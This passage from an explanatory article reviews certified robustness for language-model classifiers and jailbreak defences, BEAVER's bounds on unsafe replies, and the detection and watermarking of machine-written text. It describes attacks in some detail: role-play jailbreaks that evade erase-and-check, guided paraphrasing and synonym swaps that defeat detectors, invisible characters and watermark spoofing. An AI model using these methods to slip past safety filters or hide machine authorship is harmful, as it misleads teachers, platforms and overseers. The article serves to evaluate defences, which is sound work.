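If p is 0.9 and the shares are 0.95 and 0.05, the formula gives 5 edits. Even a unanimous vote gives only 6. Raising p to 0.95 increases that maximum to 13, but leaves the classifier with about one word in twenty.

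| Task | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

The classifier was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that is small by current standards. For spam and unreliable news, the median is the highest value the formula allows at the deletion rate used, so the classifier gave the same label to nearly every copy of a typical text with nine tenths of the words deleted. Spam evidently contains many separate clues. A single "not" can reverse the meaning of a film review, which may be why smoothing reduced accuracy most on film reviews. *AdaptDel* (2025) extends the method by varying the deletion rate with the length of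 the text.

Deleting words works much less well for a chatbot, which can't do much with a request that has lost nine tenths of its words.

### Extensions to larger models

Two later methods apply smoothing to larger models by hiding fewer words or filling the gaps. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5 on classification and school mathematics. Their method makes copies of a text with random words replaced by synonyms, discards copies whose meaning has drifted, and takes a vote among the model's answers to the rest. On average, the certificates covered 1.58 swapped words for sentences from film reviews, 3.51 for news topics and 1.16 for mathematics problems. These figures apply to a shortened input, because a language model first reduces each text to its most informative words. An attacker edits the full text, where one swap might also change which words are kept.

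Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertMoE*, studied mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. They applied two older word-hiding methods to three such models with 14 to 42 billion parameters. For sentences from film reviews, standard attacks broke 33 to 39 per cent of the certificates while staying within the certified region. The researchers attribute these failures to the router, since changing a word can change which experts the model uses.

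CertMoE therefore works in two stages. It first certifies that the selected experts stay within a somewhat larger pool, then certifies the label for a model restricted to that pool. The attacks broke 0 to 12 per cent of its certificates for film reviews and 0 to 17 per cent for news topics. It also issued far fewer certificates, with the share of film-review sentences certified for at least one changed word falling from 86–96 per cent to 22–64 per cent.

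The amount of hiding is a likelier cause than the router, because smoothing's proof doesn't depend on what happens inside the model. The tests hid only 20 per cent of the words, so a changed word stayed visible in about 80 per cent of the copies. In the worst case the label flips in all of those, and then no majority could certify even one changed word. The methods issue certificates anyway because they multiply the worst-case shift in the vote by a factor between 0 and 1, which they estimate from samples. CertMoE uses such factors too, and CluCERT's formula contains a similar one. Unless the factor is 1, the certificates don't fully cover the worst case, so these radii are closer to estimates of robustness than to proofs. CERT-ED's formula has no such factor.

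Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply a smoothing certificate to jailbreaks of Llama-3. The certificate covers only prompts in which the attacker changes no more than a stated number of tokens, all outside the fixed part of the prompt. They report that the success rate of gradient attacks fell from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent, while the model kept 94.1 per cent of its usefulness on ordinary requests. The fall in attack success is an empirical result rather than a proved one.

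### BEAVER: covering the replies instead of the prompts

All these certificates cover many inputs and one label. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the prompt fixed and covers the replies. A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, and BEAVER bounds the total probability of the acceptable ones. A fixed program, called the oracle, checks whether a reply is acceptable, for example by searching it for any of a list of private email addresses.

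BEAVER is a form of branch and bound. It always takes the most probable text it hasn't yet settled. If that text is a complete reply, the oracle checks it. Otherwise, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every next token.

Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and something else with 0.1. After A the reply ends with probability 0.8, so the complete reply "A" has probability 0.48, and the oracle accepts it. After B it ends with probability 0.9, so "B" has probability 0.27, and the oracle rejects it. After these three runs of the model, we know that the probability of an acceptable reply is between 0.48 and 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. The remaining 0.25 belongs to replies BEAVER hasn't explored. These limits have no sampling error, and they stay valid if the user stops the program early.

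Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 300 prompts per task, each combining a request with adversarial instructions. They called a prompt risky if the chance of an unacceptable reply was above 10 per cent and safe otherwise. Prompts labelled "open" are those that BEAVER could not classify as either.

| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxic text: risky / safe / open |
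|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

On toxic text, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method did. But the sampling method, like BEAVER, had to give limits free of sampling error, so it could count only the exact replies it had drawn. An ordinary statistical test is much less demanding, and it also works for long replies and closed models. If 29 independent replies are all acceptable, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of an unacceptable reply is below 10 per cent.

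BEAVER needs the model's exact token probabilities. The tests capped replies at 16 or 32 tokens, far shorter than a typical chatbot answer, and the number of texts to explore grows quickly with length.

It also gives no guarantee against an attacker who changes the prompt. Changing one word changes the probabilities, so the verification has to start again. Wadhwa and colleagues partly address this by drawing prompts at random from a large collection. They conclude with 95 per cent confidence that, for every model, at least 42 per cent of the prompts in their privacy test are risky. This describes the collection well, but it gives no guarantee about prompts that an attacker chooses deliberately.

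### What the guarantees are worth

The strongest argument for certificates is how poorly the alternatives have done. Adaptive attackers broke all twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues retested. By contrast, knowing how erase-and-check works doesn't help an attacker find a 20-token suffix that gets past it, provided the filter recognises the plain request. With a certificate, the developer also doesn't have to guess which attacks to test. BEAVER offers a similar benefit for downloadable models, since anyone with the weights can recompute its limits before using the model.

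The main objection is that attackers rarely have to stay inside the region. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Many of the prompts used role play or hypothetical scenarios and expressed the harmful request in the wording itself, so there was no suffix to delete. Changing the number of tokens that erase-and-check deleted made no difference to the attacks' success rate, even though nobody had adapted the prompts to the defence. These results don't contradict the theorem, because it doesn't cover such prompts.

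Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that a certificate doesn't show that the answer is right. A classifier that gives every input the same label has a perfect certificate everywhere. An input that an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate, which then guarantees that the wrong answer is stable. They also warn that attackers can use published certificates to learn where not to search. This criticism comes partly from inside the field, since one of the four, Benjamin Rubinstein, also worked on CERT-ED.

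Even a perfect verifier would need someone to specify what it should prove. A list of email addresses and a rule against certain unsafe commands in code are both exact specifications. For toxic text, BEAVER used another neural network as its oracle, so a proof about that network's classifications includes its mistakes. Wadhwa and colleagues reply, correctly, that benchmarks and contests for human attackers depend on the same kind of judge. But people can read the successful attacks in a contest and discard the false ones, as Nasr and colleagues did, whereas BEAVER's limits add up large numbers of classifications that nobody has read.

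## Detecting machine-written text, and why it is a different problem

A certificate for a spam filter guarantees that a few edits won't change the filter's label. The underlying assumption is that the message has a correct label and the edits don't change it. Whether a machine wrote a text, however, depends on how the text was produced, which the words may not show. A person and a chatbot can both write "Thank you for your email", and no detector could tell the two copies apart.

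Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes detection as an inverse problem, in which the detector has only the text and must infer the process that produced it. Unlike the interrogator in Alan Turing's imitation game, it can't question the writer.

| | Adversarial robustness | Detection of machine-written text |
|---|---|---|
| What is judged | A network's answer to an altered input | The origin of a finished text |
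| What counts as an error | A wrong answer, where the right one has stayed the same | Flagging a person's text, or missing a machine's |
| Who the adversary is | Whoever alters the input | Often nobody; sometimes a writer hiding the use of a machine |
| What a guarantee would say | No input in a stated region changes the answer | At most a stated share of people's texts get flagged |

Sometimes there is no agreed right answer about whether a text is machine-written. An image of a 7 still shows a 7 after faint noise is added, but an essay that a student wrote and a chatbot polished has two authors. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), the commercial detector GPTZero flagged 65 per cent of human texts after a language model had made "extremely minor" edits, and its rival Pangram flagged 43 per cent. Whether those flags are mistakes depends on how AI text is defined. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and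 colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, count any text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even if the model changed only 2 per cent of the words. Pangram's developers call a text AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a threshold.

### Trained classifiers and probability tests

A trained classifier learns from examples labelled as human- or machine-written. OpenAI built one in 2019 to recognise text from its model GPT-2, and Pangram is a current commercial example. Such a classifier can learn any pattern that separates its examples, but it may do badly on genres, languages or models that the examples don't cover.

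Statistical tests use a language model to measure how probable a text is, and they need no labelled examples. The simplest detectors flag text that is too predictable, whereas perplexity filters block GCG's suffixes for being too improbable. These detectors can wrongly flag a person who writes predictably, and can miss a chatbot's text when an odd prompt makes it less predictable.

*DetectGPT* (2023) introduced a test that compares a text with its own near neighbours. A model tends to produce text close to a local peak of its own probability, so small changes usually make the text less probable. Human text shows no such tendency. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) sums up the procedure in three steps:

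1. Make many slightly reworded copies of the text with a second model.
2. Compute the log probability of the original and of each copy.
3. Subtract the copies' average from the original's value. A clearly positive difference points to a machine, and a difference near zero to a person.

In a made-up example, if the original text has a log-probability of −200 and its altered copies average −215, the difference is 15. If the original has −240 and the copies average −241, the difference is only 1. Fast-DetectGPT avoids scoring the copies by using the probabilities of alternative tokens at each position.

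Binoculars, introduced in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), compares two models. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, call them the observer O and the performer P. The score is a ratio:

Σᵢ log p_P(xᵢ) / Σᵢ Σᵥ p_O(v) log p_P(v).

The numerator measures how unlikely the actual tokens xᵢ are under P, and the denominator measures how unlikely the tokens v that O predicts in the same positions are under P. An unusual subject raises both, so the ratio partly corrects for it. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

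Recent general-purpose chatbots can also detect machine-written text. Desai and colleagues gave each model one document at a time, with a fixed prompt asking who wrote it. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, answered correctly 55 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 94 per cent.

### The green-list watermark

A developer can also make the model leave a trace on purpose. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, do this by slightly favouring a different half of the vocabulary at each step:

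1. Use the previous token to set a random number generator, by a rule that only key holders know.
2. With this generator, divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
3. Add a constant δ to the score of every green token, then pick the next token as usual.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without running the model. If the text has T tokens, G of them green, and the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, then

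z = (G − γT) / √(T·γ·(1 − γ)).

A writer who doesn't know the lists should choose a green token about half the time when γ is 0.5. A 200-token text would then have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. If 140 are green, z is 40/7.07 = 5.7, and a count that high would occur by chance in about one in 130 million texts.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z exceeds 4. At that threshold, the formula implies about three false positives in 100,000. In their test with δ = 2, passages of 200 tokens contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and 98.4 per cent of the passages were flagged.

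The watermark is weak where the model has little choice of next token. If two tokens are equally likely and one is green, δ = 2 raises the green token's chance from 50 to 88 per cent. But if a red token has a 99 per cent chance and the rest are green, δ = 2 lowers its chance only to 93 per cent. The next token is often this predictable in standard lines of code, memorised passages and stock phrases such as "The quick brown", which nearly every writer and model continues with "fox".

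The false-positive figure also holds only if the tokens behave like independent coin tosses. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article gains a green token each time it repeats the name. Counting each pair only once removes this error. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adds that the z-score is imprecise and gives more false positives in practice than the formula predicts.

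Unlike other detectors, a watermark detector checks only whether a model using a particular key produced the text. The absence of a watermark is no evidence of a human author, because the text may come from a model that doesn't use one.

### Accuracy when nobody tries to evade

The best detectors now make very few mistakes on full-length English text written entirely by a machine. Desai and colleagues tested several on 36,427 documents averaging about 750 words. To measure false positives, they used 9,687 English texts that they trusted to be human-written. Two of the team work at Pangram Labs and Google DeepMind, which make the two detectors in the first rows of the table below.

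Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors on writing by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and on human passages from before ChatGPT. The Decoder reports the figures in *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) studied passages of 10 to 200 tokens by two small open models, setting a separate threshold for each length.

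| Test | Detector | Human texts flagged | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 97% |
| Desai and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 of 9,687 | 97% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram, GPTZero | 0 of 495 | at least 99.3% |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (3.8%) | at least 99.3% |
| Janga and Zhan, 200 tokens | Binoculars | 5% (target) | 59% |
| Janga and Zhan, 10 tokens | Binoculars | 5% (target) | 10.5% |

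Finding no errors in 9,687 texts is strong evidence of a low error rate, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Independent data also suggest a low rate. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. However, it caught only 71 per cent of machine text on the study's non-English benchmark.

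A chatbot used as a detector could score misleadingly well on an old benchmark that it saw in training. Desai and colleagues therefore added 200 stories published by people or generated by models after the detectors' training data ended. Accuracy on these stories was at most 3.4 per cent lower than on the older fiction.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that Pangram's performance largely held up on passages under 50 words, while the other detectors' performance varied from case to case. In Janga and Zhan's test, Binoculars used two 7-billion-parameter models that are now old, so its 59 per cent at 200 tokens is not the limit of what detectors can achieve at that length.

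### Non-native writers

The best-known warning about false accusations is a 2023 study, recounted by Schnell, in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 per cent of the essays as machine-written. When ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6 per cent. AI editing made the essays look more human because several of the detectors relied on perplexity, and the plain vocabulary of second-language writers is easy to predict.

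A later study by Jiang and colleagues, which Schnell contrasts with this one, found that detectors built for essays in a graduate admissions test did not disadvantage non-native writers. The seven detectors of 2023 were not specialised in this way. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words.

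*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) was better able to separate language from authorship because it used 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers, each paired with a version that a native-speaking editor had corrected. On manuscripts from before 2023, false-positive rates ranged from 0.0 per cent for Binoculars to 100 per cent for a simple test of token ranks, with Fast-DetectGPT at 25.2 per cent and OpenAI's old classifier at 93.1 per cent.

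The last two detectors flagged the corrected versions just as often, so non-native phrasing can't be the main reason for the highest rates. Their default thresholds are useless for academic prose. The wording did matter for some other detectors. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate by 6.4 percentage points and lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, by 9.1. Whether detectors are biased against non-native writers therefore depends on the detector, the threshold and the kind of text.

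### Putting a limit on false accusations

When few writers use AI, most of a detector's flags can be false, as with filters for rare harmful requests. In Schnell's example, one essay in 100 is machine-written, and a detector catches 95 per cent of the machine-written essays and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. Only 16 per cent of its flags are correct. If it caught 97 per cent and wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent, about 99 per cent of its flags would be correct.

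A buyer can set a maximum false positive rate, which Jabarian and Imas call a policy cap, and reject any detector that exceeds it. Pangram was the only detector in their test that met a cap of 0.5 per cent without losing accuracy.

Conformal prediction goes further and gives a guarantee for almost any detector, however crude. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, applied it to machine-written text. The user needs a detector that gives higher scores to more machine-like texts, and a collection of m texts known to be human:

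1. Score all m human texts.
2. Score the new text, and count how many of the human texts score at least as high. Call this number k.
3. Compute p = (1 + k)/(m + 1).
4. Flag the text if p is no larger than the chosen rate α.

With 999 human texts and α at 1 per cent, the detector flags a new text only if at most nine of them score at least as high. If a person wrote the new text and it comes from the same population as the collection, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 texts, so it has a 1 per cent chance of landing in the top ten. The proof assumes nothing about how the detector works. A collection of 50 texts would be too small, because p could never fall below 1/51, or about 2 per cent.

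Length needs separate treatment. Many detectors average a score over the tokens, and an average over few tokens varies more, so more short human texts cross a fixed threshold by chance. If the average human score doesn't depend on length, Janga and Zhan show that a threshold with a false-positive rate of α at n₀ tokens has a rate at n tokens of

1 − Φ(z · √(n/n₀)),

where Φ(z) = 1 − α. A rate of 1 per cent at 200 tokens becomes 12.2 per cent at 50. For Binoculars with a 5 per cent threshold set at 200 tokens, the formula predicts 36 per cent at ten tokens, and the measured rate was 29.4.

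A plain probability test erred in the other direction. Its model assigned lower probabilities to short human passages, so the false-positive rate at ten tokens fell to 1 per cent, and the test detected hardly any machine text. Zhu and colleagues, and later Janga and Zhan, therefore calibrate separately for each range of lengths. In Janga and Zhan's tests, this brought the average false-positive rate within 0.1 percentage points of the 5 per cent target for every detector and length.

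The guarantee applies to the collection as a whole, so the error rate for one kind of text can be much higher. At 50 tokens, a single threshold wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of passages overall, but 13.2 per cent of Wikipedia passages and 0.8 per cent of news passages. A university that calibrates a detector on all its students' essays could likewise wrongly flag non-native writers far more often than the overall rate suggests. It would need a separate calibration set for those writers. A robustness certificate is stricter in this respect, since it covers every input in its region, however unusual.

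Calibration also does not make a weak detector strong. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested detectors on Kazakh and found that one off-the-shelf classifier flagged 87.6 per cent of 50-word human excerpts as machine-written. Statistical tests calibrated on Kazakh text kept false positives between 0.6 and 1.4 per cent, but missed much of the machine text. Janga and Zhan suggest that a detector should decline to answer in such cases. When they required a detector to catch at least half of the machine texts at a given length before answering, only Binoculars at 200 tokens qualified, and none qualified when they required 80 per cent.

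### The limit for any detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that no detector can exceed. It concerns the AUROC, which is the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The limit depends on the total variation distance, TV, between the two kinds of text:

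TV = ½ Σₓ |P_machine(x) − P_human(x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible texts. TV is 0 if people and machines write every text equally often, and 1 if they never write the same one.

TV is also the largest possible gap between the share of machine texts and the share of human texts that any rule flags. The share caught is therefore at most the false-positive rate plus TV, and never more than 1. Averaging this maximum over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1 gives

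AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

For TV = 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, a detector could then catch at most 21 per cent of machine texts. Catching 90 per cent at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

The theorem is not in dispute, but the pessimistic conclusion also depends on the assumption that TV shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues supported this with estimates for four sizes of GPT-2, in which the larger models came closer to human web text. The same inequality implies that a detector can catch 97 per cent of machine text with 0.01 per cent false positives only if TV is about 0.97 or more, so the human and machine texts in Desai and colleagues' collection must overlap very little. GPT-2 only imitated web text, whereas developers train chatbots to answer in a preferred style, which probably keeps their writing distinctive.

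But overlap varies with the kind of text. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust LLM-Generated Text Detection through Matched Conditional-Response Probing* that Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.9999 on essays, 0.78 on Yelp reviews and 0.70 on computer code by older chatbots. Their own detector reached 0.90 on the code, so part of the shortfall on code came from Binoculars rather than a theoretical limit.

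### More text, more evidence

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that we can infer little about detection from many texts from the limit for one. Their example is a social media account that may be a bot. Suppose 60 per cent of a bot's posts and 40 per cent of a person's contain an exclamation mark, and the posts don't differ otherwise. TV is then 0.2. Flagging accounts based on whether a single post contains an exclamation mark catches 60 per cent of bots and wrongly flags 40 per cent of people.

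A detector that takes 100 independent posts from one account and flags it if more than 50 contain the mark catches 97.3 per cent of bots and wrongly flags 1.7 per cent of people. Using 100 posts instead of one raises TV from 0.2 to 0.96 and the AUROC limit from 0.68 to 0.999. In general, TV for n independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, and the number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/TV², where TV is the value for a single sample. Halving the single-sample TV therefore roughly quadruples the number of samples needed but doesn't make detection impossible. Chakraborty and colleagues extend the argument to longer texts, whose tokens depend on one another.

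Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on how much text there is. A platform can collect a year of posts, but a teacher may have only one 300-word essay. The argument also holds only if all the samples come from one source, which isn't true of an account whose owner writes some posts and generates others.

Editing can make machine-written text impossible to detect, however long it is. Li and colleagues model writing as a process in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, and an editor can replace a share of the machine's tokens. Suppose the machine never gives any next token more than 1.25 times the probability that a particular human writer would give it. Then replacing one token in five (1 − 1/1.25) can make the machine's text follow that writer's distribution exactly, so no amount of text will reveal the source. With fewer replacements, a suitable test's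 error rate falls towards zero as the text grows. Ordinary proofreading is unlikely to make the right replacements, but someone who wants to evade a detector can look for them.

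## Attacks on text detectors: where the two problems meet

A detector classifies text as human-written or machine-written, so an attacker can search for changes to a text that flip its answer. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked trained classifiers, probability tests and watermarks this way in *Red Teaming Language Model Detectors with Language Models*. In their threat model, the attacker sees at most the detector's scores. They also assume that any language model used for the rewriting is protected by the same kind of detector or watermark as the model that wrote the text, because otherwise the attacker could get the text from an unprotected model.

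One attack replaces up to a fifth of the words with synonyms that a language model suggests. The weaker version doesn't query the detector, while the stronger one queries it about 70 times per text and keeps the combinations of synonyms that score lowest. The other attack adds an instruction about writing style to the chatbot's prompt. A program finds this instruction by trial and error on 50 examples.

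The table gives the AUROC for continuations of news stories, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Detector | Text written by | No attack | Synonyms, no queries | Synonyms, with queries | Change of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | GPT-2 XL | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.04 | – |
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | ChatGPT | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Green-list watermark | GPT-2 XL | 0.99 | 0.92 | – | – |

An AUROC of 0.04 means that DetectGPT nearly always rated the human text as more machine-like than the machine text. The watermark held up best, but its AUROC understates the loss. At a 1 per cent false positive rate, it caught 96 per cent of the texts before the attack and 35 per cent afterwards. These texts were 100 tokens long, so they contained little evidence of the watermark. OpenAI's classifier caught only 30 per cent without an attack and 5 per cent after the change of style.

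In the tests on OpenAI's classifier, human raters found the altered news stories slightly less fluent, scoring them 2.5 to 2.7 out of 3, compared with 2.8 for the originals. Synonyms can also change the facts, which might not matter to a spammer but would matter to a student. In one of the paper's examples, a news story about breast cancer becomes partly a story about bone cancer.

### Blind attacks and guided ones

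Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Stumbling Blocks*, tested weaker attackers, who know nothing about the detector. They ran 12 attacks on eight detectors, including typing errors, synonyms, paraphrasing and unusual prompts, and found that performance fell by 35 per cent on average. Probability tests lost about 40 per cent of their AUROC on average, trained classifiers about 10 per cent, and the watermark 1 per cent on the attacks that could be run against it.

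Probability tests did badly because they treat predictable text as machine-written, and a typing error is very improbable. A handful of errors in a text of about 120 tokens made most of the detectors worse than guessing. The team tried making DetectGPT ignore the least probable tokens, which raised the AUROC of one version under typing errors from 0.27 to 0.60, still far below the 0.85 it had without an attack.

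In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) use a detector to guide a language model as it paraphrases a text one token at a time. At each step the model proposes several likely tokens, the detector scores the text with each of them, and the program keeps the token that makes the text look most human. The guiding detector can be different from the one the text is later tested on. The table gives the percentage of machine texts caught at a 1 per cent false positive rate, with an old OpenAI classifier as the guide.

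| Detector | No attack | Plain paraphrase | Guided paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 76.8 | 61.6 | 14.2 |
| RADAR | 12.4 | 14.0 | 4.4 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.3 | 32.6 | 0.3 |
| Green-list watermark | 100 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Watermark with one fixed green list | 99.9 | 60.9 | 29.4 |

Across the eight detectors tested, guided paraphrasing reduced detection by 88 per cent on average and plain paraphrasing by 30 per cent. Cheng and colleagues suggest that good detectors all learn to recognise human writing in roughly the same way, so a text that evades one tends to evade the others. However, several of the detectors were weak to begin with, and none was a current commercial product.

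GPT-4o rated the guided paraphrases 4.48 out of 5 for quality and the plain ones 4.75. Cheng and colleagues call the difference statistically insignificant because the error bars overlap. But the ranges they report are standard deviations, which measure how much individual ratings vary, not how uncertain the averages are. With 100 texts of each kind, a gap of 0.27 would be nearly three standard errors. The guided paraphrases are probably slightly worse, though no people rated the texts.

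Some newer detectors are less affected by rewriting. *IdeaLens* (2026) reports results on seven sets of disguised or altered machine-written text. On average, Pangram 4 caught 4.9 percentage points fewer of these texts than of unaltered ones, while EditLens-3B caught 42.6 points fewer. These sets are fixed, and fixed attacks made chatbot defences look far stronger than they were, so the detector results may also be too favourable.

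A single round of ordinary paraphrasing has also become less effective. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors on texts paraphrased by DIPPER, a model from 2023. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, Binoculars detected 74 per cent of the original machine texts and 68 per cent of the paraphrased ones. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms reduced its detection rate to 30 per cent. This substitution barely affected the AUROC of the two trained classifiers, which rely less on the probability of each word.

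### What paraphrasing does to a watermark

In the earlier example of a green-list watermark, 140 of 200 tokens were green and z was 5.7. If a paraphrase leaves 115 green, then

z = (115 − 100)/7.07 = 2.1,

which is well below the threshold of 4. About one human text in 60 would reach 2.1 by chance, so the detector can't lower its threshold that far without accusing many people.

The paraphrase has removed 25 of the 40 extra green tokens, leaving 15, or 7.5 per hundred tokens. At that rate, z reaches 4 in a text of about 710 tokens, so the same style of paraphrasing can hide the watermark in a short answer but not in a long essay.

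### Making human text look machine-written

An attacker may also want a detector to flag text that no machine wrote, or to attribute text to the wrong machine. *MarkSec* (2026), a study of attacks on watermarks, calls forging a watermark "spoofing". The forger usually has to learn part of the secret rule, then steers another model towards the tokens that the detector counts. An abusive message could then appear to come from a company's chatbot.

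Detectors that don't use a watermark have no secret for an attacker to learn. Shill and Nandi set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of unaltered human documents, then altered human and machine texts in the same ways. When they inserted invisible characters, which don't change how the text looks, a simple probability test flagged 98 per cent of the human documents in one collection and all 1,440 in another. Binoculars flagged 62 per cent of the first collection and 31 per cent of the second. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2 per cent of the first collection when it used a weak language model, but 99.9 per cent when it used the stronger pair of models that its developers recommend.

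Most robustness tests miss this problem because they alter only the machine texts. With that setup, the invisible characters seemed to improve the simple probability test, raising its AUROC from 0.75 to 0.996. When the human texts had them too, the AUROC was 0.58.

This matters to people accused of using AI, because their text can change without any attacker. Shill and Nandi point out that human writing routinely goes through grammar correction and formatting. In one of their tests, translating human documents into another language and back made RADAR flag 37 per cent of them. Invisible characters, at least, are easy to remove, and removing them before scoring brought the simple test's false-positive rate back from 98.5 to 1.0 per cent. An accused writer therefore has good reason to ask whether the checker did this.

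The writer also has to deal with people reading the score in different ways. Schnell notes that "98% AI-generated" could mean the probability that a machine wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks machine-written. Agreement between detectors is weak confirmation, because they can share the same bias. In the 2023 study of 91 essays by non-native speakers, all seven detectors flagged 18 of the essays, and 89 were flagged by at least one.

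### Adversarial training of detectors

RADAR's developers trained it against a paraphrasing model that learned to evade it. The protection is mostly limited to that kind of attack. In Cheng and colleagues' test, RADAR caught slightly more texts after plain paraphrasing, but guided paraphrasing reduced its detection rate from 12.4 to 4.4 per cent, and to 3.1 per cent when RADAR guided the paraphrasing.

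Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, describe this as a general weakness of earlier methods, which defend against attacks that the developers already know. They trained a detector together with an attacker that works as follows:

1. Estimate which words matter most to the detector's decision, using a separate model whose gradients it can see.
2. Replace these words one at a time until the detector's answer changes.
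3. Restore each original word if the attack still works without the replacement.

Because both learn at the same time, the detector is trained on easy attacks first and harder ones later. In tests with 16 kinds of attack, the average success rate was 5.53 per cent against the trained detector and 6.20 per cent against the best earlier defence. Six of the attacks used the detector's outputs or internal state, which makes this a better test than a fixed set of texts. But the detector's developers chose the attacks, and the twelve chatbot defences had also looked strong in their developers' tests.

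Li and colleagues assume that nobody alters human text, because an attacker has no reason to. But an attacker might alter it so that a detector flags it as machine-written, which is called spoofing, and ordinary software also alters text. A detector that learns to treat signs of tampering as signs of a machine could become more likely to flag innocent writers, and a test that alters only machine text would not show this.

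### Watermarks with guarantees

Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, made the green-list watermark easier to analyse by using the same list at every position. In the original scheme, each token determines the list for the next one, so a single edit can change whether two tokens count as green, rather than only one as with a fixed list.

Suppose again that 140 of 200 tokens are green. If an attacker replaces any 11 tokens, at least 129 green ones remain, so z is at least 4.1 and the detector still flags the text. In the original scheme, the same reasoning guarantees detection only up to five replacements. Zhao and colleagues prove that the fixed list is twice as robust to edits as the original scheme, and that the number of edits it tolerates grows in proportion to the length of the text. This guarantee is a certificate in the same sense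 as for images, where the perturbation region is now the set of all texts within a certain number of edits.

Paraphrasing changes far more than 11 tokens, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that counting edits doesn't capture paraphrasing. The fixed list still caught more paraphrased text than the original scheme. After ChatGPT reworded texts based on Wikipedia, the fixed list caught 87 per cent of them at a 1 per cent false positive rate, compared with 57 per cent for the original scheme. For answers to questions, the figures were 44 and 33 per cent.

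A fixed list is also easier to learn from samples, which helps both evaders and forgers. The guarantee against false positives holds on average over random choices of the list, so once a developer has chosen one, a writer whose favourite words are green will tend to score high in everything they write.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Robust Watermark For Large Language Models*, applied randomized smoothing to a neural network that detects a watermark. They add noise to the words' embeddings and shuffle the words within groups. The certified radius for the embeddings is the same as for images, σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). For word order it is λ·(p_A − p_B), where λ sets the amount of shuffling and p_A and p_B are again the limits on the two answers' shares of the vote. The guarantee covers human text too, so changes within these radii can't turn a certified "human" verdict into a "watermarked"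 one.

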